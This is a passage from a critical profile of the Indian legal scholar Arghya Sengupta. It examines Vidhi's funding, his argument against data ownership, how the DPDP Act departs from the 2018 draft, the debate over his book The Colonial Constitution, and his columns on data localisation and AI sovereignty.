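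Vidhi's donors at that time included the Mahindra Group, the Pirojsha Godrej Foundation and Rohini Nilekani, a philanthropist whose husband, Nandan Nilekani, was the architect of Aadhaar. Vidhi had helped with the Aadhaar Act and was now involved in the data protection bill, so a donor's family had an obvious interest in its work, though not necessarily a financial one.

Sengupta replied that conflict "cannot be eliminated", because taking money from anybody creates one. "My answer to that is transparency", he said. Vidhi accepted no foreign or retail funding and published details of its donors on its website. Sunil Abraham, who ran the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, thought Vidhi was credible to the government because it took no foreign money.

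Disclosing donors is a fair answer to concerns about their influence, up to a point, because readers who know who paid for a policy paper can discount it accordingly. But Sengupta would not tell Agarwal and Rautray what Vidhi earned from a typical government project, and Hegde had also wanted to know how much of the government's advisory spending went to Vidhi.

Transparency is a much weaker answer to Hegde's first objection. Both roles were public, so there was nothing left to disclose, and citizens cannot discount a clause in a statute as they might an opinion. The usual remedy is to give up one of the roles. Sengupta could have left the court case to the government's many other lawyers, or joined the committee after the hearing.

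None of the critics identified a provision that a donor or client had influenced, and some of the evidence suggests there was no such influence. Datar, who argued for the petitioners in Puttaswamy, sat on Vidhi's board. The committee's report also said that Parliament should amend the Aadhaar Act, which Sengupta had worked on, "to bolster data protection".

### Why the committee rejected data ownership

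The Srikrishna Committee submitted its report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, to the government with a draft bill on 27 July 2018. The report called the individual a "data principal" and the body that processes her data a "data fiduciary". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to act loyally and carefully for a person who depends on them.

Under the committee's proposals, a data fiduciary would normally need consent that was free, informed, specific, clear and revocable, and would have to process data fairly and reasonably. People could see and correct their data, and an independent Data Protection Authority would enforce the law. The state could process data without consent to deliver welfare. Companies would have to keep at least one copy of most personal data in India, a subject Sengupta has also written about in his columns.

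Critics attacked the bill's exemptions for the state, its rules on storing data in India and its lack of surveillance reform. Others complained that it did not make people the owners of their data, as TRAI had recommended, with companies as "mere" custodians. Sengupta argued in The Wire in August 2018 that ownership was philosophically flawed, legally counter-productive and unworkable in practice.

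He first argued that owners can sell, lease or give away what they own, but that it makes little sense to lease your credit history or give away your sexual orientation. Some people use "ownership" to mean control over who knows such things. He did not object to that, but thought consent and a fiduciary's duties would secure that control better than ownership would.

Much personal data also has no single creator. If Sumi photographs Krish and Tania, it is unclear whether the picture belongs to her or to them, and whether Krish owns more of it if he stands in front. A website may infer from someone's browsing that he likes football and beaches. The inference is his personal data, but the website's algorithm produced it. An ownership regime would also need a price for every click and "like", and Sengupta did not see how anyone could set one.

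He also objected that the state might compulsorily acquire personal data for a public purpose if it paid compensation, as it can with property. He argued too that companies would write the sale of data into their terms of service, and that once people had sold their data, they would have no rights over it.

The objection about terms of service seems the strongest, because few people read them and fewer can negotiate them. The questions about leasing and giving are less persuasive, because companies routinely trade lists of addresses and credit records, so a market in them is possible, even if undesirable.

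Suppose a man with diabetes records his blood sugar in an app that reminds him to take insulin. Its terms of service let the company share his records with "partners", and an insurer offers to buy them. If he owned the records, the terms could require him to sell them to the company, which could then resell them. Under the duty Sengupta prefers, the man has entrusted his records to the company for the reminders, so it must use them as he authorised and with care for his interests, whatever the contract says. If it sells them to the insurer, it betrays that trust and he is entitled to compensation. Sengupta compared this to a patient's relationship with a doctor, and credited the American legal scholar Jack Balkin with the idea.

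The article partly criticised TRAI, his own client. He worked for TRAI from 2015 to 2018, according to his CV, and had represented it in Puttaswamy a year before the article. The criticism counts against any suggestion that he simply repeated what clients wanted. But the article identified him only as working at Vidhi and sitting on the committee, which is less disclosure than his own standard of transparency would require.

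Some privacy campaigners were also wary of ownership. The digital rights group IFF (2017) had urged TRAI to treat data protection as more than a property right. In *Data as Property*, Sonkar and Shukla didn't endorse ownership either, but they thought Sengupta had dismissed it too quickly. They took up his point about compulsory acquisition. Article 31A of the Constitution shields laws that acquire property from challenge under the rights to equality (Article 14) and to various freedoms (Article 19). It does not mention Article 21, on life and personal liberty, which has been the main basis for control over personal information since Puttaswamy.

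A law acquiring personal data would therefore have to be fair, just and reasonable, which is arguably much harder to show than the public purpose that Article 31A requires. Extending Article 31A's protection to cover challenges under Article 21 would probably violate the basic structure doctrine. This argument answers his fear of acquisition well, but it depends on the right he had asked the Court not to recognise. It does not help the man with the insulin app, whose problem is with a private company.

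### Whether the fiduciary idea fits

Bailey and Goyal (2020), in *Fiduciary relationships as a means to protect privacy*, examined the model Sengupta preferred, as it appeared in the government's revised bill of December 2019. They found that Indian courts use the word "fiduciary" much more narrowly than the bill does. Courts have held that banks are not fiduciaries to their clients, nor examination boards to their students, although both hold confidential information. Parliament can impose similar duties on anyone who processes data, but it is doubtful whether "fiduciary" is then the right word.

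Their more serious objection was about loyalty. A trustee must put the beneficiary's interests first. The committee's report repeatedly referred to users' "best interests", but the 2019 bill used the phrase only once, about children. Otherwise it required good faith, so that companies would use data in ways people could predict. The insulin app could meet that standard by telling its user plainly that it sells records to insurers and obtaining his consent, even though the sale would hardly be in his interests.

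Bailey and Goyal did see a use for a real fiduciary standard, because Indian contract law has no general duty of good faith. But they thought the bill had mostly adopted the vocabulary of such a standard, while its obligations were much like those in the European Union's data protection regulation. They also noted that its exemptions for the state and employers left people least protected where the difference in power was greatest. These criticisms don't undermine Sengupta's case against ownership, but the alternative he offered depends on duties that the bill did not fully impose.

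### From the 2018 draft to the DPDP Act

The government withdrew the 2019 bill in 2022, after a parliamentary committee had proposed 81 amendments. Parliament passed a shorter law, the DPDP Act, in August 2023. Sengupta's CV says that the Srikrishna Committee "drafted India's data protection law", but the Act differs a good deal from the committee's bill.

The Act keeps the terms "data fiduciary" and "data principal", the emphasis on consent that people can withdraw, and the rights to see and correct data. It still requires parental consent for users under 18 and lets the state process data without consent to provide benefits. But it has no separate category of sensitive data and no general rule that a copy of the data must stay in India. A Data Protection Board, whose members the central government appoints, replaces the independent authority. The government can also exempt its own agencies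 from the Act on grounds such as security and public order.

The Act also omits the general duty to process data fairly and reasonably, which was the part of the 2018 draft closest to the duty of care Sengupta had described. Data fiduciaries must still keep data secure and report breaches, but the Act does not require them to be loyal to the people whose data they hold.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The government issued the rules under the Act in November 2025, with a three-stage timetable. The provisions that create the Board applied at once. Those on consent managers, which are services for giving and withdrawing consent, followed after a year. The main duties and rights were to begin after eighteen months, so companies have until May 2027 to comply.

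Critics also object that the Act gives individuals no right to compensation. The Board can impose penalties of up to Rs 250 crore, but the money goes to the government. In *Compensating the data principal*, Viswanathan, Kanjamala and Viswanathan found only one route to payment under the Act. Section 31 lets the Board send a complaint to mediation, where the company may agree to pay. This works only if the Board is willing to refer the case and the company is willing to settle with someone who may not have a lawyer.

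Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that victims could seek remedies outside the Act by suing for negligence or breach of confidence, or by complaining under consumer law that the service was deficient. Where the state is responsible, a victim could claim for a breach of fundamental rights, which Puttaswamy makes easier. Courts could use the Act's duties as the standard of care in such cases. The Act also repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which allows people to seek compensation from companies whose negligent security exposed sensitive data. The repeal is due to take effect with the Act's main duties.

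This omission affects a central part of Sengupta's argument. In 2018 he told people who wanted to own their data that they would be better off with a fiduciary, partly because they could claim compensation if it betrayed them. If the insulin app sold its user's records without his consent, the DPDP Act would let the Board fine the company, but the user would have to seek compensation under another law. The government and Parliament made that choice, and it does not show that his original proposal was wrong, but his best reply to supporters of data ownership no longer describes Indian law.

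According to his CV, Sengupta has since joined a high-level government committee on DigiLocker, the state's online store for documents such as driving licences and academic certificates. The committee is meant to strengthen the rules for the service and make life easier for citizens and businesses. A government body holds the data, and the DPDP Act allows the government to exempt its own agencies.

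## Books on the Constitution and newspaper columns

In most of his work for governments, Sengupta took the Constitution as given. In *The Colonial Constitution* (2023), which he describes in his CV as a bestseller, he asked where the Constitution came from and whether it suits India. He argued that India's founders kept much of the state the British had built, including powers the British had used against them.

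### The argument of *The Colonial Constitution*

The Constituent Assembly, which wrote the Constitution, first met on 9 December 1946. Britain then governed India under the Government of India Act 1935, which Indian nationalists had reviled as a "charter of slavery". Sengupta thinks the Assembly began with the wrong question. He told the journalist Karan Thapar in a 2023 interview for The Wire that its members asked how to adapt the 1935 Act when they could have asked what kind of India they wanted.

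By Sengupta's count, 150 of the 239 articles in the first draft copied the Act or drew on it, according to Sahgal's review, which shares the book's title, *The Colonial Constitution* (2024). These articles covered such matters as the executive, Parliament and the powers of the Supreme Court. The publisher's description of Sengupta's book says that more than a third of the Constitution was borrowed. The two figures are compatible, since the final text had 395 articles.

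Sengupta conceded to Thapar that borrowing a structure does not by itself make a constitution colonial. He cares more about the powers that came with it. The Constitution gave Indians fundamental rights that no colony had enjoyed, but it also gave the state many ways to restrict them. Article 21 protects life and personal liberty, except where the state follows a "procedure established by law". The Assembly dropped the words "due process", which would have given people more protection. It also authorised preventive detention, which means locking people up for what they might do, although many members had known its brutality under the British. One member, Somnath Lahiri, complained that the rights seemed to be written from a police constable's point of view. Sengupta attributes these choices partly to the communal violence of the time, which made members anxious about public order.

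He also objects to how much power the Constitution gives the central government. In 1946, in a last attempt to prevent Partition, a British Cabinet Mission proposed a centre in charge of little more than foreign affairs, defence and communications. Sengupta agrees that this plan was unworkable, but he thinks its failure discredited the idea of a weaker centre, so the Assembly chose a strong one and gave villages no power of their own. He calls the result a government that "towers over the citizen".

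He gave further reasons at a public discussion of the book, which ThePrint reported in *Need to engage with Constitution, not worship it*. India has the longest constitution of any country, and he traced its detail to a colonial belief that "the natives cannot be trusted" with democracy. Its dense legal language is hard for most Indians to read. Article 312 kept the imperial police service under a new name, without retraining its officers or changing their incentives.

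The second half of the book presents three other visions for India, from Gandhi, the Hindu Mahasabha and B. R. Ambedkar. Gandhi wanted a republic of largely self-sufficient villages. The Mahasabha, a Hindu nationalist party, wanted a strong centre and an undivided subcontinent. Sengupta found that the Mahasabha's draft drew as heavily on colonial ideas as the Constitution itself, because lawyers of every party then saw the Anglo-American model as the most advanced.

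He seems to regret two other omissions more, village government and enforceable social and economic rights. The Assembly mostly put those rights among "directive principles", which courts cannot enforce. Deccan Herald's *An open shut case*, a critical review by a senior advocate in Bengaluru, notes that he accepted the practical reasons for both decisions. Gandhi's village republic had no successful model, and Ambedkar feared that powerful villages would make it harder to end untouchability. A poor country would have struggled to deliver economic rights.

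Sengupta now wants limited changes to the Constitution rather than a new one, because he thinks India is too polarised to agree on a replacement. He told Thapar that obsolete clauses, such as one on jute exports, should go, and that the country should rethink preventive detention and heavy centralisation. He left open what legal form the changes should take. On 2 October 2023, Gandhi's birthday, The Hindu published a shorter appeal by Sengupta (2023), *A time to articulate new constitutional ideas for India*. His CV describes its subject as the need to reconsider "original, novel visions of the Constitution".

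### Whether "colonial" is the right word

The Deccan Herald reviewer thought the book failed to support its title. The reviewer argued that a clause's British origin did not make it colonial, because the Assembly had debated its options and chosen deliberately, and that a republic in which every adult can vote and enforce rights in court was a sharp break with the past. Thapar similarly argued that Partition and the need to absorb more than 560 princely states explain the strong central government better than colonial habit does. He also pointed out that Japan's government dominated its citizens after 1868, though Japan had never been a colony.

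Sengupta replied that by "colonial" he meant a continuation of British rule. He also said that "there could equally be a book called The Anti-Colonial Constitution", and that it would also be true. This is a large concession, because if both titles are true, "colonial" describes only parts of the Constitution.

Still, the argument that the Assembly chose deliberately does not fully answer his complaint about preventive detention. Even if the Assembly had good reasons to keep that power, Indians would still be subject to one that their former rulers had used to control them. I think this narrower claim is the strongest part of the book, and even some of its critics accept it.

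The word "colonial" also becomes less useful the more it covers. When Thapar suggested that the Cabinet Mission's weak centre was the truly colonial option, Sengupta answered that both were colonial. Sahgal, who works at Vidhi, defends the book in a similar way. He reports the reviewer Tundawala's argument that the Assembly broke with colonial practice by removing group-based rights for religious minorities, and replies that the emphasis on national unity has colonial roots too. If both dividing and uniting Indians were colonial, it is hard to see how the Assembly could have avoided the label.

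Some of the book's evidence is about officials who ignore the Constitution. In March 2020, health workers in the northern city of Bareilly made migrant labourers squat in the road and sprayed them with disinfectant. Sengupta wrote that the Constitution "had shown its true colours" there. Thapar said that the officials had violated the Constitution, and that any further blame belonged to judges who failed to act. Sengupta thought this view put too little blame on the Constitution itself, because officials behave this way when the law gives the state huge powers.

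He also cited research by his Vidhi colleagues, which found that in 2021 the police arrested 5.8 million people and detained another 8.66 million without legal process. According to ThePrint, he called this a reality that the Constitution sanctions. But Article 22 requires the police to bring an arrested person before a magistrate within 24 hours, unless they are using a preventive detention law. Sengupta gave the example of officers locking someone up for two days because they dislike his face, which would break that rule. The figures are at least as much evidence of weak enforcement as of flaws in the Constitution's text.

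Fali Nariman, one of India's most respected advocates, agreed at the same discussion that the Constitution was needlessly long and had a colonial past, but he credited it with keeping the country together. He wanted Indians to deal with its faults one at a time and to "improve ourselves and not the Constitution".

Sengupta's own remedy for abuse of power is not obviously better. Thapar defended the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, as a check on a prime minister with a large majority. Sengupta answered that such checks make only a marginal difference, and that voters who dislike a government can remove it. Voting is little help to the labourers in Bareilly, who could not have removed anyone by themselves. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his criticism of the NJAC judgment, in which he faulted the Supreme Court for neglecting checks and balances.

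The most detailed objection concerns Gandhi's alternative, which Singh (2025) tested in *The Gandhian Constitution Was Never an Alternative* against the standards that Sengupta applied to the real Constitution. Shriman Narayan Agrawal wrote the draft, and Gandhi endorsed it with some hesitation. Villagers would elect a council of five to eleven members. The presidents of these councils would form the next council up, and so on through five levels to a national one. A vote of 75 per cent could recall a village councillor, but nobody could recall members at the higher levels. Villagers would therefore have no direct way to remove the national government.

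The Gandhian draft also made rights depend on performing duties, the first of which was to be faithful to the state. Singh thinks this would have given the state an ideal basis for sedition charges. If the trouble with the 1950 Constitution is that the state can too easily override people's rights, Agrawal's draft would have been worse. Singh acknowledges that Sengupta noticed some of these problems, but complains that Sengupta still faulted the Assembly for passing over the draft.

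In his defence, Sengupta says he wanted the Assembly to consider other ideas but did not endorse any of them. He told Thapar that nobody could return to a pre-modern state, and that local government need not mean rule by caste councils. He cited the constitutional amendments of the 1990s that strengthened elected local government. Those amendments also support his critics' argument, since they show that India could decentralise within its existing Constitution.

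Other reviewers were more worried about politics. Kumar (2024), in *Motivated Attempt To Denigrate The Constitution*, noted that the book came out as people seen as close to the ruling party were suggesting a new constitution. Bibek Debroy, the Prime Minister's chief economic adviser, had called for one in August 2023. More surprisingly, Countercurrents (2024) grouped Sengupta with members of religious minorities who call the Constitution colonial because they find it too Hindu. Sengupta has publicly rejected Debroy's timing, and whether the Constitution is colonial does not depend on who else calls it that. Kumaraswamy (2023), in *The Constitution*, was more sympathetic and thought the document needed more than minor changes.

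### Kashmir, daily life and Radhabinod Pal

A year earlier, Sengupta had published *Hamin Ast: A Biography of Article 370* with Jinaly Dani, Kevin James and Pranay Modi. Article 370 had given the state of Jammu and Kashmir special autonomy until the government ended it in 2019. The book is a history of the legal relationship between the state and the Union. *The Working of the Indian Constitution* (2024), which he edited with Omita Goyal, is about how the Constitution affects people's daily lives. Its contributors include doctors, anthropologists and photographers as well as lawyers.

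He has also been working on a biography of Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge at the Tokyo war crimes trial after the Second World War. Pal dissented, finding every Japanese defendant not guilty, and accused the United States of creating an international order for the rest of the world while staying outside it. The book will explain the judgment through Pal's nationalism, his work as a professor in India, his postcolonial thought and his belief in Asian solidarity, according to *The New Internationalist* (2025), the project description from STIAS, an institute for advanced study in South Africa. It is meant to show that international law can be seen from a distinctly Global South perspective. Sengupta's CV of May 2026 does not list the biography among his books, so it had probably not been published by then.

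Pal is a difficult hero for such a project. In a podcast episode with the historian Partha Chatterjee, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy introduces his dissent as either principled or dangerously flawed, depending on whom one asks. Post-war Japan celebrated him, while Western lawyers have criticised his reasoning for decades. Pal may have been right that the victors applied one law to Japan and another to themselves, but that alone would not make the defendants innocent, and a good biography will have to treat the two questions separately.

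### The newspaper columns

Sengupta is a columnist for The Telegraph and The Times of India and, according to his CV, has written more than 200 opinion pieces. Many are about judges and the Constitution. In others, he argues that laws should be written in simple language, that India's many languages should be preserved, and that India should define its place in a changing world order. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy lists 19 of his pieces from April 2018 to July 2019, at least seven of them about technology.

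Sengupta (2022) wrote his Telegraph column *Take a fresh look* in August, just after the government had withdrawn its data protection bill and promised a "comprehensive legal framework" in its place. He found this ironic because the government had refused to give the Srikrishna Committee the time it had requested to design such a framework.

The committee had wanted a "fourth way" in privacy law. In Sengupta's account, American law protects people from the state but less from big technology companies, Chinese law subordinates people to the state, and European law is so heavy that it is a goldmine for lawyers. Sengupta, who helped write the committee's bill, admitted that it had ended up looking "a bit like GDPR-lite", a reference to the European Union's data protection regulation.

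He was much harder on the parliamentary committee that revised the bill. He thought its version would endanger privacy, choke the digital economy and give surveillance agencies more freedom than they needed. Campaigners had demanded that Parliament examine the bill, hoping for stronger privacy, and he told them to be careful what they wished for. The warning is reasonable, but it could put people off parliamentary scrutiny altogether, even though a parliamentary committee gave Sengupta his own start in 2010.

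The column then proposed a new package of laws to stop companies from tracking children across websites and mining their data for profit. The laws would also require offices to accept paperless procedures, so that people need not supply photocopies of an identity card the state already holds. They would open up data that does not identify anyone, such as traffic data that could help Bangalore decide where to extend its metro. They would serve the poorest users first, whom he described in Gandhi's terms as the last person in the queue.

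Parliament followed some of this advice a year later. The DPDP Act restricts the tracking of children and advertising aimed at them, but its exemptions for government agencies go against his advice on surveillance.

### National control over technology

Many of the columns are about who controls the technology that Indians use. In July 2018 Sengupta welcomed the Srikrishna Committee's draft bill in a column with the words "asserts our sovereignty" in its headline. That December he called for "a digital Dandi March", a reference to Gandhi's 1930 walk to the sea to make salt in defiance of a British monopoly. The headline was a call for India to push data localisation, the rule that companies must store data inside the country, to preserve sovereignty and enable fair competition.

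The comparison is striking but fits only in part. Foreign companies do profit from Indian data, as Britain profited from Indian salt. But localisation is a government order, unlike Gandhi's march, which broke a government's law. It could also make more data easily accessible to the state, which Sengupta later described as towering over its citizens.

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) examined the Indian government's four stated aims for data localisation. It found that localisation would not advance two of them, preventing foreign surveillance and better enforcing data protection law. Keeping data in India does not strengthen the government's legal claim to it, and India would do better to establish regulatory jurisdiction directly. The other two aims were economic growth and police access. Indian police often struggle to get data collected in India but stored abroad, because the two countries'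 laws conflict. This is a real problem, but it concerns policing more than sovereignty or competition.

By 2022 Sengupta also wanted India to attract data from abroad. In *Take a fresh look* he argued that most data will flow to countries whose laws the European Union considers adequate, or that have their own data-sharing agreements, and he wanted India to be one of them. A country can seek foreign data and still keep copies of its own at home, but if every country did the same, India would have much less to attract.

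In *Vanishing boundaries*, a February 2019 column, he warned that social media platforms might threaten the nation state. In May he wrote another column about social media and the democratisation of public discourse. The two subjects are in tension, since a platform that weakens a government's control may also give its critics a hearing.

The Telegraph published Sengupta's "New Colonialists" on 18 February 2026. His CV describes it as a piece "on preserving sovereignty and autonomy in the AI age". India hosted an international AI summit that month, and the Brookings Institution published a report on the same subject.

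In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues concluded that almost no country can control everything AI depends on. The necessary minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people are spread across the world, and a few countries or companies dominate some of them. They put India in a middle group, with strengths in several of these areas but not all. They also warned that national AI projects can waste public money, protect inefficient firms or become tools of digital authoritarianism.

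They instead recommended "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, fixes the weaknesses it can, and uses several suppliers and common technical standards so that it can switch suppliers. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as the capacity to make independent decisions, and by that definition a country can have a good deal of it without building everything itself. Preserving "sovereignty and autonomy" could mean this or something closer to self-sufficiency, which their report gives strong reasons to doubt. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among Brookings's donors and stand to gain from open markets. Brookings disclosed the donations and said they had not influenced the findings.

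Four months later, on 12 June, the US Department of Commerce gave the AI company Anthropic 90 minutes to restrict its two most powerful models to American citizens. Anthropic withdrew them from the market altogether, which gave India a practical reason to worry about dependence. *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition*, an opinion piece in ThePrint about the withdrawal, argued that India was more exposed than its recent progress suggested and should help lead a group of countries in response. This proposal is closer to managed interdependence than to a digital Dandi March.
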